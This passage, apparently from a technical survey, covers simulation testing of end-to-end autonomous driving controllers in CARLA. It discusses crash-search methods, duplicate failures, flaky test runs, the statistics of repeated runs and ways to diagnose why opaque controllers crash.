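The search stops after a fixed number of clips per drive. Naziri and colleagues started with 120 routes and removed those on which the controller already failed, leaving 103 for InterFuser and 111 for Transfuser. They compared Foresee with clips from random places and with SelfOracle, a program that considers a moment risky if the camera image looks unfamiliar. They also tried a simpler version of Foresee that takes the first road users to come near the car, without checking their paths. With up to four 10-second clips per drive, the methods found these numbers of collisions, averaged over three repetitions:

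| Way of choosing the clips | InterFuser | Transfuser |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour forecasting | 94 | 28 |
| SelfOracle | 65 | 23 |
| Random | 33 | 21 |
| Nearby road users only | 30 | 34 |

The benefit of forecasting depends heavily on the controller. For InterFuser, forecasting found almost three times as many collisions as random choice. For Transfuser, forecasting was only slightly better than random choice. The simplest rule found the most collisions for Transfuser, but it needed 384 clips, compared with 179 for forecasting.

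An exhaustive search on InterFuser, with a clip around every second of every drive, found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours. Forecasting found its 94 in 6.4 hours, or 40% of the collisions in about a tenth of the time.

Foresee can also run after another search method. Over two rounds, DriveFuzz found 33 new failures of InterFuser, and Foresee found another 31 on routes where DriveFuzz had found none.

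A search that relies on a single danger signal can miss failures. In the exhaustive search, some failures came from moments when the original time to collision was more than 30 seconds, which a search for only low values would have skipped. Weather can matter too, although EpiTESTER's network gave it the lowest priority of all parameters. When Naziri and colleagues set the weather in their clips to heavy rain and fog and changed nothing else, InterFuser crashed 36 times and Transfuser 10 times.

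### Counting different failures

A search that has found one crash tends to find similar ones, because it keeps making small changes to its best test cases. If InterFuser fails to detect cars in a certain position, a genetic algorithm may return 50 crashes that differ only in the colour of the sky, and fixing that one fault would prevent them all.

The studies handle duplicate failures differently. Lu and colleagues keep one test case per search, so a search of 1,000 simulations yields at most one failure. Yang and colleagues merge violations that are close in time and place. This can combine two separate faults at the same junction, and it can still count one fault many times across the map. Naziri and colleagues count every collision. In their exhaustive search, the 10-second clips start one second apart, so a single near miss can appear in about ten of them, and the 233 collisions could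 come from far fewer faults.

Researchers also measure how varied the test cases are. Map coverage, which Yang and colleagues use, is the share of points spaced 5 m apart that the ego vehicle drove over. Wu and colleagues use several measures for the behaviour of the other cars:

- **The number of different action sequences.** If two episodes use the same five instructions in the same order, they count once.
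- **Hamming distance,** the number of positions at which two sequences differ. If two sequences share three of their five instructions, the distance is 2.
- **Dynamic time warping,** which compares how the cars moved relative to each other and allows one episode to run faster or slower than the other. If the same cut-in happens a second later, the distance stays small.

The agent with separate rewards produced more varied tests on all these measures. The difference in the number of sequences was negligible, but the cars' relative movements varied much more from episode to episode.

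Varied tests don't necessarily reveal different faults. Twenty lane crossings at twenty junctions give good map coverage even if the controller makes the same mistake each time. Sorting crashes by type helps a little. About 70 of the 94 InterFuser collisions that Foresee found were side collisions with other vehicles, so a tester could start by examining a few of those, though the count alone doesn't establish that they share a cause.

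### Crashes that other cars or the simulator cause

The easiest way to cause a collision is often to make another car drive into the one being tested. A search that rewards collisions will find such cases unless the tester rules them out, so researchers restrict what the other road users can do.

Lu and colleagues make pedestrians walk at normal speeds and place the added car at least 5 m from InterFuser. They state no minimum distance for the pedestrian, so the search could in principle succeed by placing one directly in front of the car. Wu and colleagues let CARLA's autopilot carry out the agent's instructions, which keeps lane changes smooth and speeds within the limit, but the agent can still tell a car to brake hard for no reason.

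In the PAFOT program, NPC vehicles move between eight squares around the ego vehicle and can go only to a neighbouring square. A car in the front-left square can move to the square directly in front of the ego vehicle or the one directly to its left, but it can't jump to the rear-right square. This rule excludes impossible movements, but it doesn't guarantee that the ego vehicle has a way to avoid a crash.

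The same problem affects the results of misbehaviour forecasting. Naziri and colleagues describe their changes as small and realistic because they stay within what CARLA allows, but the random steering command can be anything from full left to full right. Steering the nearest car towards InterFuser would naturally cause side collisions, which are the most common type in the results. InterFuser had driven every original route without a crash, so crashes were avoidable in the original situations, but they may not be in some of the altered ones. The comparison between the methods is still fair because they all use the same alterations, but the 94 collisions are weaker evidence about InterFuser itself.

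Searches can also exploit faults in the simulator or in the scoring. Naziri and colleagues found that some CARLA maps have invisible objects on the road, and that NPC vehicles placed there immediately collided with them. They therefore place each vehicle slightly above the road and let it drop. They also check that a replacement car fits into the gap, because a longer model could otherwise touch its neighbour at the start. Wu and colleagues reward an agent for slowing InterFuser down. The agent could have earned this reward by blocking InterFuser completely, so they set it to zero whenever InterFuser's car doesn't move.

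A tester should replay a sample of the crashes before counting them, and look for vehicles that overlap at the start, objects that no camera can see and cars that move in impossible ways. Running a rule-based expert such as PDM-Lite through the same test cases can also show that a crash was avoidable. If the expert crashes too, the test case needs a closer look, though the expert may have made a mistake. Because a search deliberately collects dangerous cases, the share of its tests that end in a crash does not measure how often the controller would crash in ordinary driving.

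### Scenarios from language and diffusion models

Language models can write test scenarios from a description such as "a cyclist swerves around a parked van". *PlannerForge* (2026) lists seven systems that generate CARLA scenarios from text, two of them from 2026. *CARLA-GS* (2026) gives the language model a narrower task. The model receives the recorded paths of all vehicles and a dangerous behaviour chosen by the user, then picks the vehicle best suited to that behaviour and which side of the ego vehicle it should threaten.

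Diffusion models generate the movements themselves. Such a model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible path remains. To create a dangerous situation, researchers add guidance, which shifts each step towards a goal such as coming closer to the ego vehicle. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a guided model controls one hostile car while the other vehicles follow a standard car-following rule. The system under test reacts to the hostile car, so the conflict develops during the drive instead of following a script. These tests run in nuPlan, where the system under test is a planner.

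Strong guidance can make the traffic less realistic. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) treats this as a trade-off that the tester can adjust, and *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) criticises existing learned generators for insufficient realism and control. (The "end-to-end" in that title describes the generator, not the controller under test.)

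*RiskStage* (2026) turns recorded street scenes from the nuScenes dataset into dangerous variants, 549 for training end-to-end driving models and 119 for testing them. In open-loop tests, the variants exposed the models' weaknesses more effectively than the original scenes. The researchers then trained three models further on different mixtures of original and dangerous scenes. In open-loop tests on the dangerous scenes, all three had the fewest collisions when this further training used only dangerous scenes. But in ten closed-loop scenarios, they scored highest when dangerous scenes made up a quarter or half of the training data.

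## Repeating tests when results vary between runs

In one merging test by Li and colleagues, InterFuser waited at the edge of a main road while another car approached from 11.3 m away. A stationary vehicle was 400 m beyond the merge. The researchers ran this test five times without changing anything. InterFuser merged safely twice and waited safely once. In the other two runs, it hit the arriving car once and was hit by it once.

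A single run would therefore have passed or crashed by chance. With this gap, the researchers tried 14 positions of the stationary vehicle, and in 12 of them the five runs didn't all end the same way. Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without any change to the program or the test.

### Where the variation comes from

Li and colleagues repeated every test because they had noticed that CARLA can produce different sensor data for the same state of the simulated world. The developers had seen something similar years earlier. CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018) compares the images from two runs on the same machine with the same random seeds, and some pixels differ. (A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices.)

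| Source | What differs between runs | How to control or measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator timing | The order in which rendering and physics tasks finish | Use synchronous mode, keep the computer's load moderate, compare sensor data frame by frame |
| Random traffic | Vehicle models, traffic lights, drivers' choices | Fix every seed and vehicle model |
| Graphics-card arithmetic | The last digits of the network's outputs | Run the network several times on one saved frame |
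| Training seed | The network's initial numbers and the order of its training data | Train the same design several times |

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names rendering, physics calculations and tasks that run in parallel as causes of flaky simulation. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) repeated scenarios in CARLA and found that the positions of cars and pedestrians deviated from the average by up to 59 cm. The deviation stayed within 1 cm only when the computer's load was 75% or less and the run ended at the first collision. Running many simulations at once on one computer may therefore make the results less repeatable.

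Fixing the traffic seeds helps, but results can still vary between runs. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) fixed the traffic seed, the traffic lights and the model of every vehicle, and ran CARLA in synchronous mode. Many of their tests still gave different results from run to run.

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics card splits long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. The difference is usually tiny, but it can push a value across a threshold.

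The training seed matters only for claims about a design or a training method. The released InterFuser network has fixed weights, so someone testing it has no training seed to vary.

To find out which source of variation takes effect first, a tester can look for the earliest difference between two runs. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this for TransFuser++ on all 220 Bench2Drive routes. No route produced identical runs. On 217 of them, the runs differed within the first three sets of sensor data, or 0.15 seconds, so the researchers attribute the differences to how CARLA sets up a scenario. They expect CARLA to become much more repeatable if its developers fix this. But the other three routes began identically and still diverged within about 0.6 seconds, which suggests that other causes would soon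 make runs diverge even after such a fix.

*Beyond Infraction Scores* describes five runs of one CARLA test with the same seed that matched exactly until a collision. The physics engine then produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The lower score probably reflects one more vehicle collision, since the older Leaderboard multiplies the score by 0.6 for each one, and 53.7 × 0.6 is 32.2.

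### How a small difference grows

In a closed loop, a difference in one frame can affect all later frames. Suppose InterFuser's network gives the arriving car a probability of 0.501 in one run and 0.499 in another. The hand-written code can put the car on its object list in the first run but not in the second, so InterFuser may start moving four frames earlier in the second run. The arriving car covers 1 m in those 0.2 seconds. InterFuser switches from waiting to merging somewhere between gaps of 10 and 12.5 m, so at a gap of 11.3 m, a change of 1 m can determine whether it waits or merges.

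Osikowicz and colleagues tracked this growth by multiplying together the similarities of all sensor readings and commands up to each moment. The product fell below 10% after 12 seconds. Small differences are enough to cause this drop, because 12 seconds contain 240 steps with two values each, and the product would fall as far even if every value were 99.5% similar.

Differences between runs can also shrink. For example, a car that starts 2 cm further left usually steers back to the middle of the lane. All 220 routes produced diverging runs, but on 124 of them, all ten runs had the same number of infractions of every type.

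The controller influences how much results vary between runs. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested two expert programs three times each in a scenario with a hard-braking vehicle. The rule-based PDM-Lite drove at exactly the same speeds each time, while the speeds of Think2Drive, which learned by trial and error, varied substantially.

### How often verdicts change

Amini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of flakiness. A test is *hard flaky* if its verdict changes between runs. *Soft flakiness* is the difference between the highest and lowest values of a measure across runs, such as the minimum distance to another car. If the test requires at least 0.5 m and two runs give 0.4 m and 0.6 m, the soft flakiness is 0.2 m and the test is also hard flaky. If the runs give 3 m and 5 m, the soft flakiness is 2 m, but the test is not hard flaky because both runs pass.

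The researchers ran 100 random tests with Transfuser ten times each. Forty of the tests were hard flaky on the lane-keeping requirement, but only 4 on distance to other vehicles. Of 1,000 tests with Pylot, a modular system that also drove in CARLA, 1.2% were hard flaky on lane keeping and 6.4% on distance. The researchers suggest that end-to-end networks react more strongly to small changes in the image than modular ones. Their results support this for lane keeping, but not for distance to other vehicles.

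Osikowicz and colleagues count a route as flaky if the number of infractions of any type changes between runs, even if the car fails every time. In their study, 96 of the 220 routes (43.6%) were flaky. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported 31.3%. Most of the variation was in collisions with vehicles and driving too slowly. Bench2Drive's own score ignores slow driving, so it probably varies less than the 43.6% suggests.

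One of the flakiest routes had six different outcomes in ten runs. In some runs, a car on the right accelerated past the ego vehicle, cut in and caused a severe collision that ended the drive. In others, the car cut in while it was still behind, the impact was weaker, and the ego vehicle finished the route.

The same researchers tested a different controller in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, and found only 3 flaky scenarios among 1,000. Flakiness is therefore not inevitable in simulation, though CARLA's controllers can't run in MetaDrive without substantial changes.

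*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed few remedies apart from discarding flaky tests, which would throw away real failures. When members of Amini's team watched videos of 40 flaky tests, they found physically impossible events in only one, in which the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. The others showed unstable or slightly different driving, including collisions that happened in only some runs.

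### How many runs a verdict needs

Suppose InterFuser fails a scenario in 10% of runs. The probability that it passes five runs in a row is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so a tester who stops after five runs will probably see no failure.

After n runs without a failure, the tester can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate p. The 95% bound is the rate at which n clean runs would have a probability of only 5%:

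(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five runs, p is 0.45. A controller that fails almost half the time still has a 5% chance of passing all five.

| Clean runs | Probability if the true failure rate is 10% | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at 5 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 73% | 63% | 15 minutes |
| 5 | 59% | 45% | 25 minutes |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 50 minutes |
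| 30 | 4% | 10% | 2.5 hours |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3% | 8.3 hours |

For more than about 20 runs, the bound is close to 3/n. The crash rate is similarly uncertain when some runs fail. Two crashes in five runs, as in the merging test, are compatible with any crash rate from 5% to 85%.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the simulator reproduces a drive exactly, 100 runs give no more information than one, so the tester should change something small between runs, such as moving the starting position by a few centimetres.

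A single run can miss many failures. When Amini and colleagues ran 1,000 random tests of Pylot ten times each, they found 66 in which it came too close to another vehicle at least once. With one run per test, they found 19. They report much larger gains for CARLA's autopilot, including 645 failures instead of none on the same requirement, but that figure is hard to reconcile with their count of only 66 hard flaky tests for it. The repeated runs required ten times as many simulations, so the comparison doesn't show that repeating old tests finds more failures than trying new ones.

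Which is better depends on what the tester wants to know. For an average over many kinds of route, new routes usually help more. If scores vary between routes with standard deviation σ_route and between runs of the same route with σ_run, then n routes with r runs each give an average with a standard error of

√(σ_route²/n + σ_run²/(nr))

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 30 points between routes and 15 points between runs of the same route. Ten runs on each of 30 routes then give an average score with a standard error of 5.5 points. One run on each of 300 routes uses the same number of runs and reduces the standard error to 1.9 points. But one run per route can't show how often the controller fails in a particular situation.

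### Comparing two controllers

*MOVER* (2026) reports results for one controller design that researchers trained with three different seeds and tested on the 220 Bench2Drive routes:

| Result | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 89.52 | 87.41 | 89.25 |
| Success rate (%) | 78.18 | 75.91 | 77.73 |

The best and worst networks differ by 2.1 points, or five successful routes, and some of that difference may come from the simulator. The average is 88.7, with a standard deviation of 1.15. With only three values, the 95% confidence interval for the average is 88.7 ± 4.30 × 1.15/√3, or roughly 86 to 92. If another design scored 90 in a single training run, that would not be enough to tell whether it was better.

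*Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, guidance from the researchers behind the CARLA Garage code library, recommends at least three evaluations. On one benchmark, the researchers also needed three training seeds, each evaluated three times, because chance otherwise strongly influenced the results. They complain that recent conference papers have gone back to single seeds. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) evaluated each of three trained networks nine times on the 36 routes of Longest6, for a total of 972 drives per design.

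To compare two controllers, the tester should run both on the same routes with the same settings and analyse the difference on each route. This removes the large differences in difficulty between routes from the comparison. Sharing a traffic seed makes only the starts of the two runs alike, because the traffic reacts differently once the two cars behave differently. *Fail2Drive* (2026) instead pairs each route that contains something unfamiliar with an ordinary route at the same place, so that the difference in results measures the effect of the change.

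Suppose controller A succeeds on 170 of 220 routes and controller B on 176. Both succeed on 160 and both fail on 34, so A alone succeeds on 10 and B alone on 16. Only these 26 routes distinguish the two controllers. If each of these routes were equally likely to favour A or B, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would occur 33% of the time. B's lead of almost three percentage points is therefore weak evidence that B is better.

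Results should include an interval that reflects variation across routes and seeds. Runs on the same route resemble each other, so ten runs on each of 220 routes aren't 2,200 independent observations. The tester should first average the runs for each route, then repeatedly draw 220 routes at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average difference each time. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval.

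For claims about a design, the confidence interval must also account for variation between training seeds. *MOVER* compares its method with others seed by seed. If three such differences were 1, 2 and 3 points, the average gain would be 2 points, but the 95% interval would run from −0.5 to 4.5, which includes zero even though the method scored higher with all three seeds.

A simpler check is whether the conclusion depends on the choice of seeds. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares two ways of dividing driving data into training and test sets, with three training runs for each. For one model, the difference between the two was 5.4 to 6.6 points across all nine pairings of these runs, so no pairing reversed the result. The pairings are not independent, however, because they reuse the same six runs.

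**Results should include an effect size.** A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. It can be tiny even when the difference is unimportant. The effect size A₁₂ is the probability that a random result from one method beats a random result from the other, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no difference. In one of Amini and colleagues' comparisons, the p-value was below one in a billion, but A₁₂ was only 0.58.

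That p-value also seems to come from treating related observations as independent. The researchers describe comparing 20 repeated searches with 20 others, but the exact version of their test can't give a p-value that low for 20 pairs, since the minimum is about two in a million.

**Correction for multiple comparisons.** Wu and colleagues tested ten pairs of requirements on six roads, for a total of 60 combinations. If a tester compares two methods on each combination and accepts p-values below 0.05, about three comparisons will look significant by chance even if the methods are equally good. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 95%. Holm's method prevents most of these false alarms. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/60, the next below 0.05/59, and so on. Once a p-value is too large, that comparison and all the remaining ones count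 as not significant.

### Confirming a failure before reporting it

A search for crashes keeps every test case in which the controller crashed, including those where it crashed by chance. If InterFuser had a 1% chance of crashing in each of 1,000 test cases, a search that ran each one once would find about ten crashes. The controller would have a real fault, but the test cases where it crashed would be no more dangerous than the rest.

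The following rule separates repeatable failures from rare ones:

1. Replay the crash, and discard it only if the simulator caused it, for example by letting a vehicle sink through the road.
2. Run the same test case ten more times. Leave the original crash out of the count, because the search selected it for crashing.
3. If the controller crashes again, report the failure as confirmed and give the rate. Four crashes in ten runs mean a rate between 12% and 74%.
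4. If all ten runs are clean, report a single unconfirmed crash. For a serious one, such as hitting a pedestrian, add 20 more runs.

A failure that occurs in 10% of runs has a 65% chance of reappearing at least once in ten runs and a 96% chance in 30. A crash that does not reappear still belongs in the report, since the controller did crash.

The same arithmetic applies to checking a repair. If a controller crashed in 40% of runs before an update, ten runs without a crash afterwards are good evidence of an improvement, because at the old rate this would happen only 0.6% of the time. If the old crash rate was 10%, 29 crash-free runs are needed to bring that probability below 5%.

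Confirming violations can take longer than finding them. SimADFuzz found 35 violations by InterFuser in six hours. At two minutes per drive, rerunning each one ten times would take almost 12 hours. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports an average of about 13 minutes per CARLA scenario, and at that speed the reruns would take about 76 hours.

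A tester who only wants to confirm a crash can stop the first time it recurs. With a failure rate of 40%, that takes 2.5 runs on average, but estimating the rate requires all ten. Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from the first run whether a test is flaky, and repeated only the tests predicted to be flaky. For Pylot, this took 3,631 simulations, compared with 7,391 when every test was run at least twice. The search with classifiers found worse violations on three of the four requirements and milder ones on the fourth.

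Osikowicz and colleagues recommend measuring flakiness before the main experiment, with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each. At five minutes per run, this takes 25 hours. A full comparison of two designs on Bench2Drive, with three training seeds and three evaluations of each, requires 3,960 runs. At the same speed, one computer would need almost 14 days, plus the time to train six networks.

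## Finding out why an opaque controller failed

Once a crash has recurred in repeated runs, the tester can look for its cause. The recording shows the car, the pedestrian and the moment of contact. But the tester can't read the cause directly from InterFuser's network, because none of its 53 million learned parameters is labelled "pedestrian ahead" or "let the van go first".

Researchers call such a network *opaque*. A tester can see the crash, but no readable step between the images and the planned path shows what the network detected or which manoeuvre it was attempting. *DriveHierarchy* points out that benchmark results, such as a collision or a completed route, also rarely show which of a controller's abilities was responsible.

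Some networks also produce outputs that people can read, such as InterFuser's object density map or, in newer controllers, a written reason for each manoeuvre. A tester has to find out whether these outputs actually show why the controller drove as it did.

### InterFuser's failure causes

Shao and colleagues designed InterFuser's readable outputs partly so that engineers could trace failures. They collected failed cases and sorted them by cause:

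- In 45%, the network failed to detect an object, such as a vehicle or a bicycle.
- In 15%, it detected the object but got its speed, heading or a similar property wrong.
- In 15%, it misread a traffic light.

The other 25% have no stated cause. The paper doesn't give the number of failures or explain how the researchers assigned a cause to each. All the shares are multiples of 5%, so they could come from as few as 20 failures. In that case, the 45% would be nine failures, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 68%.

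A tester can find errors in all three categories by comparing InterFuser's outputs with the simulator's true state. None of the categories covers a bad path around a correctly detected car, so some of the unexplained quarter may be failures of this kind. Finding an error on the map also doesn't prove that it caused the crash. If the network misses a cyclist on the left and the car hits a lamp post on the right, the missed cyclist may be unrelated to the crash.

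### Four crashes that SimADFuzz found

Yang and colleagues examined four reproducible InterFuser collisions that their search program, SimADFuzz, had found. Each case shows how much a tester can learn from InterFuser's readable outputs about the cause of a collision.

A pedestrian crossed the road at night. InterFuser detected a moving object at first, but the object was missing at the next two moments the researchers examined, and the car didn't brake at either. The missing detection largely explains why the car didn't brake, because the safety controller can only brake for objects that the network reports, but it doesn't explain why the detection disappeared. If the log contains the raw probabilities, the tester can check whether the value fell from 0.6 to 0.45, just below InterFuser's lower threshold, or all the way to 0.02. Lowering that threshold might help in the first case but not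 in the second.

While turning left at an intersection, InterFuser moved into a side lane and collided with a red car driving next to it, even though it had identified the car. Yang and colleagues attribute the collision to a wrong estimate of the red car's speed. The safety controller forecasts where other cars will be, so a wrong estimate could explain why InterFuser didn't slow down, but it doesn't explain why the network planned a path into an occupied lane.

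InterFuser hit a stationary van while changing lanes. It had detected an object but misjudged its size, and it steered too little to avoid it. The researchers think this misjudgment caused the weak steering. However, InterFuser's steering follows the waypoints, and its steering code doesn't use the sizes on the map.

InterFuser took a right turn too wide, entered the opposite lane and collided head-on with a truck. It sent a brake command when the truck approached, but too late to stop. Detection and braking apparently worked, but the path was wrong.

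### Why the map doesn't explain the path

InterFuser has three parallel output modules, one each for the waypoints, the object density map and the traffic signals. The waypoint module doesn't receive the finished map. All three modules use the same sensor data, so the planned path may well depend on a car that the map marks. But nothing in the design forces the outputs to agree, so the network can mark a car in the next lane and still plan a path through that car.

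The map therefore explains the car's speed better than its steering. If a pedestrian is missing from the map, the safety controller will not brake for them. If the map shows a van as smaller than it is and the path passes too close to the van, the same misleading image may have caused both errors, and correcting the map would not change the path.

A planner can also make little use of the detections the network passes to it. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues suspect that this happens in UniAD. If they are right, a tester could find that every detection before a UniAD crash was correct and still not know why the car crashed.

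### Changing one thing and replaying the crash

Changing one thing and running the situation again is a more direct way to find out what a crash depended on. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did this on ten Bench2Drive routes by stopping the harness from overriding the networks' steering. They found that UniAD had depended on the harness far more than VAD had.

For a single crash, the tester only needs to replay the last few seconds. Foresee, the program by Naziri and colleagues that searches for crashes around near misses, restarts a drive midway by restoring the location, direction and model of every NPC vehicle. With InterFuser, the replay should start early enough for the tracking code to build up a history of each object's motion. The tester first repeats the unchanged replay to measure how often it ends in a crash, and then makes one change at a time:

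| Change | What it shows if the crash stops | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Give the safety controller the true objects | With correct data, the controller would have prevented the crash | Why the network's data were wrong, or whether its path was sensible |
| Remove one road user | The crash depended on that road user being there | Whether the network had taken any account of that road user |
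| Switch off one sensor | The sensor's data affected the outcome | Whether the data were misleading, or the network just drove differently without them |
| Disable the safety controller | The controller's choice of speed contributed, for example by stopping the car in a junction | Whether the rule was wrong or the data it received |
| Shift the target point | The outcome depended on the route signal | Whether the network also considered the traffic |

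**True objects.** The tester can correct the object data in stages, fixing only the missing objects, then only the speeds, then only the sizes. This separates the first two categories that Shao and colleagues list. If the crash still happens with fully correct data, the fault lies in the forecast, the speed calculation or the path. Replacing the forecast with the other cars' recorded movements then tests the forecast alone.

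**Road users.** Comparing the waypoints the network produces for a single frame with and without the red car shows whether the car influenced InterFuser's path. If the waypoints are identical, the car had no influence at that moment. If they differ, it had some influence, though not enough to keep InterFuser out of the car's lane. Removing the car from the whole run is less informative because it necessarily prevents the collision.

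Disabling a sensor may not reveal why a controller crashed, because a network that has always received lidar data may drive badly with an empty lidar grid whatever caused the original crash. A smaller change is often easier to interpret. If InterFuser stops detecting a pedestrian at night and crashes, for example, the tester could repeat the scene at noon. If InterFuser then keeps detecting the pedestrian, darkness contributed to the failure.

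If the safety controller never received the pedestrian's position, disabling it should make no difference to the pedestrian crash. If disabling it prevents the crash anyway, the controller must have been responding to something else, and the log of desired speeds should show when.

In the red-car crash, the target point marking InterFuser's route may have been in the neighbouring lane. Nguyen and colleagues describe controllers that steer towards the target point regardless of traffic. If the tester moves the target point into InterFuser's own lane and InterFuser then stays in that lane, the original lane change depended on the target point.

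Testing a change takes several replays, because InterFuser can behave differently in identical runs. In a lane-change test by Li and colleagues, with a gap of 15 m and the stationary vehicle 240 m away, it crashed in three of five identical runs and waited safely in the other two. At that rate, a single replay after a change that has no effect has a 40% chance of ending without a crash. The chance that every replay ends without a crash is 1% for five replays and 0.01% for ten.

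Any change can also prevent a crash by altering the timing. If the car arrives 0.2 s later, the red car may already have passed. The tester should therefore include a change that ought to be irrelevant, such as removing a parked car far behind. If that also prevents the crash, the crash depends on exact timing, and the other results are weak evidence of its cause.

Suppose the red-car crash happens in nine of ten unchanged replays, and in nine of ten after the tester removes a distant parked car. When the tester replaces the red car's estimated speed with its true speed, the crash happens in only one of ten, although the network still plans a path into the occupied lane. When the tester puts the target point in InterFuser's own lane, InterFuser stays in that lane and the crash never happens. The planned path therefore depended on the target point, and the wrong speed estimate kept the safety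 controller from preventing the collision. An engineer could prevent this crash by correcting either the target point or the speed estimate. The replays wouldn't show why the network gives the target point so much weight, which may be due to its training data.

### Attention and saliency maps

Researchers often draw the weights that a transformer gives to different parts of its input as an *attention map*. Shao and colleagues show that the queries for the left side of InterFuser's object density map give most of their weight to the left camera. This is a useful check that the network combines its cameras sensibly. But the pictures show the weights for the object density map, not the waypoints, so they don't explain the path.

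Attention weights can also mislead. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* that these weights don't necessarily reflect the evidence behind a decision, especially in planners with many components. The researchers instead use *saliency maps*, which show how much each part of an image affects the output. They divide the images from six cameras into small regions and search for those that matter most to the planned path. A region matters if the planner produces nearly the same path when it sees only that region and a few others, and a very different path when the region is hidden.

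To test whether the maps match the planner's behaviour, the researchers reveal the regions of a blank image one at a time, starting with the most important. With a good map, the original path returns quickly, which gives a high "insertion" score. They also hide the regions in the same order, and a good map then gives a low "deletion" score. These are the results for UniAD:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Time per sample |
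|---|---|---|---|
| RISE (random masking) | 0.735 | 0.340 | 26 minutes |
| The researchers' method | 0.776 | 0.154 | 21 minutes |
| EAGLE (more thorough search) | 0.876 | 0.153 | 106 minutes |

A tester could spend 21 minutes on a single frame shortly before an important crash, but not on every frame of a drive.

The researchers also used the maps to predict bad plans, expecting more risk when a plan depends on a few small regions or a single camera. Their collision predictions reached an AUROC of about 0.77 for all three planners. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collision receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe case, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Predictions based on the number and arrangement of visible objects reached only 0.55 to 0.64. The result held for scenes that the researchers hadn't used to fit the prediction.

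All these tests were open-loop, so no car drove the planned paths, and a "collision" meant that a planned path overlapped a recorded obstacle. A saliency map also shows only where the important regions are. If it highlights a cyclist, the network may have recognised the cyclist or mistaken them for a lamp post. Hiding regions also creates images unlike any in the training data, so part of the effect may come from the unusual image.

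### Explanations in words

Many newer controllers are vision-language-action models, which write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" before they output a path. This text provides the readable step that InterFuser lacks only if the path depends on it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, notes that some produce both the text and the path from the same visual features without using the text to choose the path. In those models, the text has the same weakness as InterFuser's object density map.

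Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by editing their explanations. They kept the images fixed, changed the text and let the model plan again. In one test they deleted the text, and in another they rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". A model might react to any change in wording, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase from the change in the path. They then compared the remaining change with the effect of blanking the cameras.

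The researchers also checked whether the original path ended on the side stated in the original text. The first two columns of numbers give the average change in the path as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Path matches the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
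| Orion, DriveLM | 7% | −1% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

The two tests rank the models in opposite ways. AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, but deleting the text changes the path more than rewriting the decision does. Text and path may agree mainly because both come from the same images. Alpamayo-1.5 responds more to the meaning of its text, but its path ends on the stated side only about as often as it would by chance. A tester who ran only one test could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about either model.

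The low match for the Alpamayo models may be partly due to how it was measured. The measurement uses only the path's endpoint, so a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction. Some of the models' statements describe such nudges around obstacles.

Manalu and colleagues also erased objects given as reasons in the models' explanations, along with the objects' shadows and reflections. The new explanations no longer described the erased objects as present, so the text does depend on the scene. But in some cases the new path didn't match the manoeuvre described in the new text.

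Answering questions about traffic correctly doesn't prove that a model plans well either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about what influences a car's behaviour in real street scenes, such as whether it would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Accuracy barely correlated with the error of the planned path (r = −0.1). With only 13 models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

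SimLingo answered only 34% of the questions correctly, although it is one of the better controllers on Bench2Drive. The comparison is rough because the questions use real images, while SimLingo's Bench2Drive score comes from CARLA. Chembu and colleagues also marked answers wrong when their program couldn't parse them.

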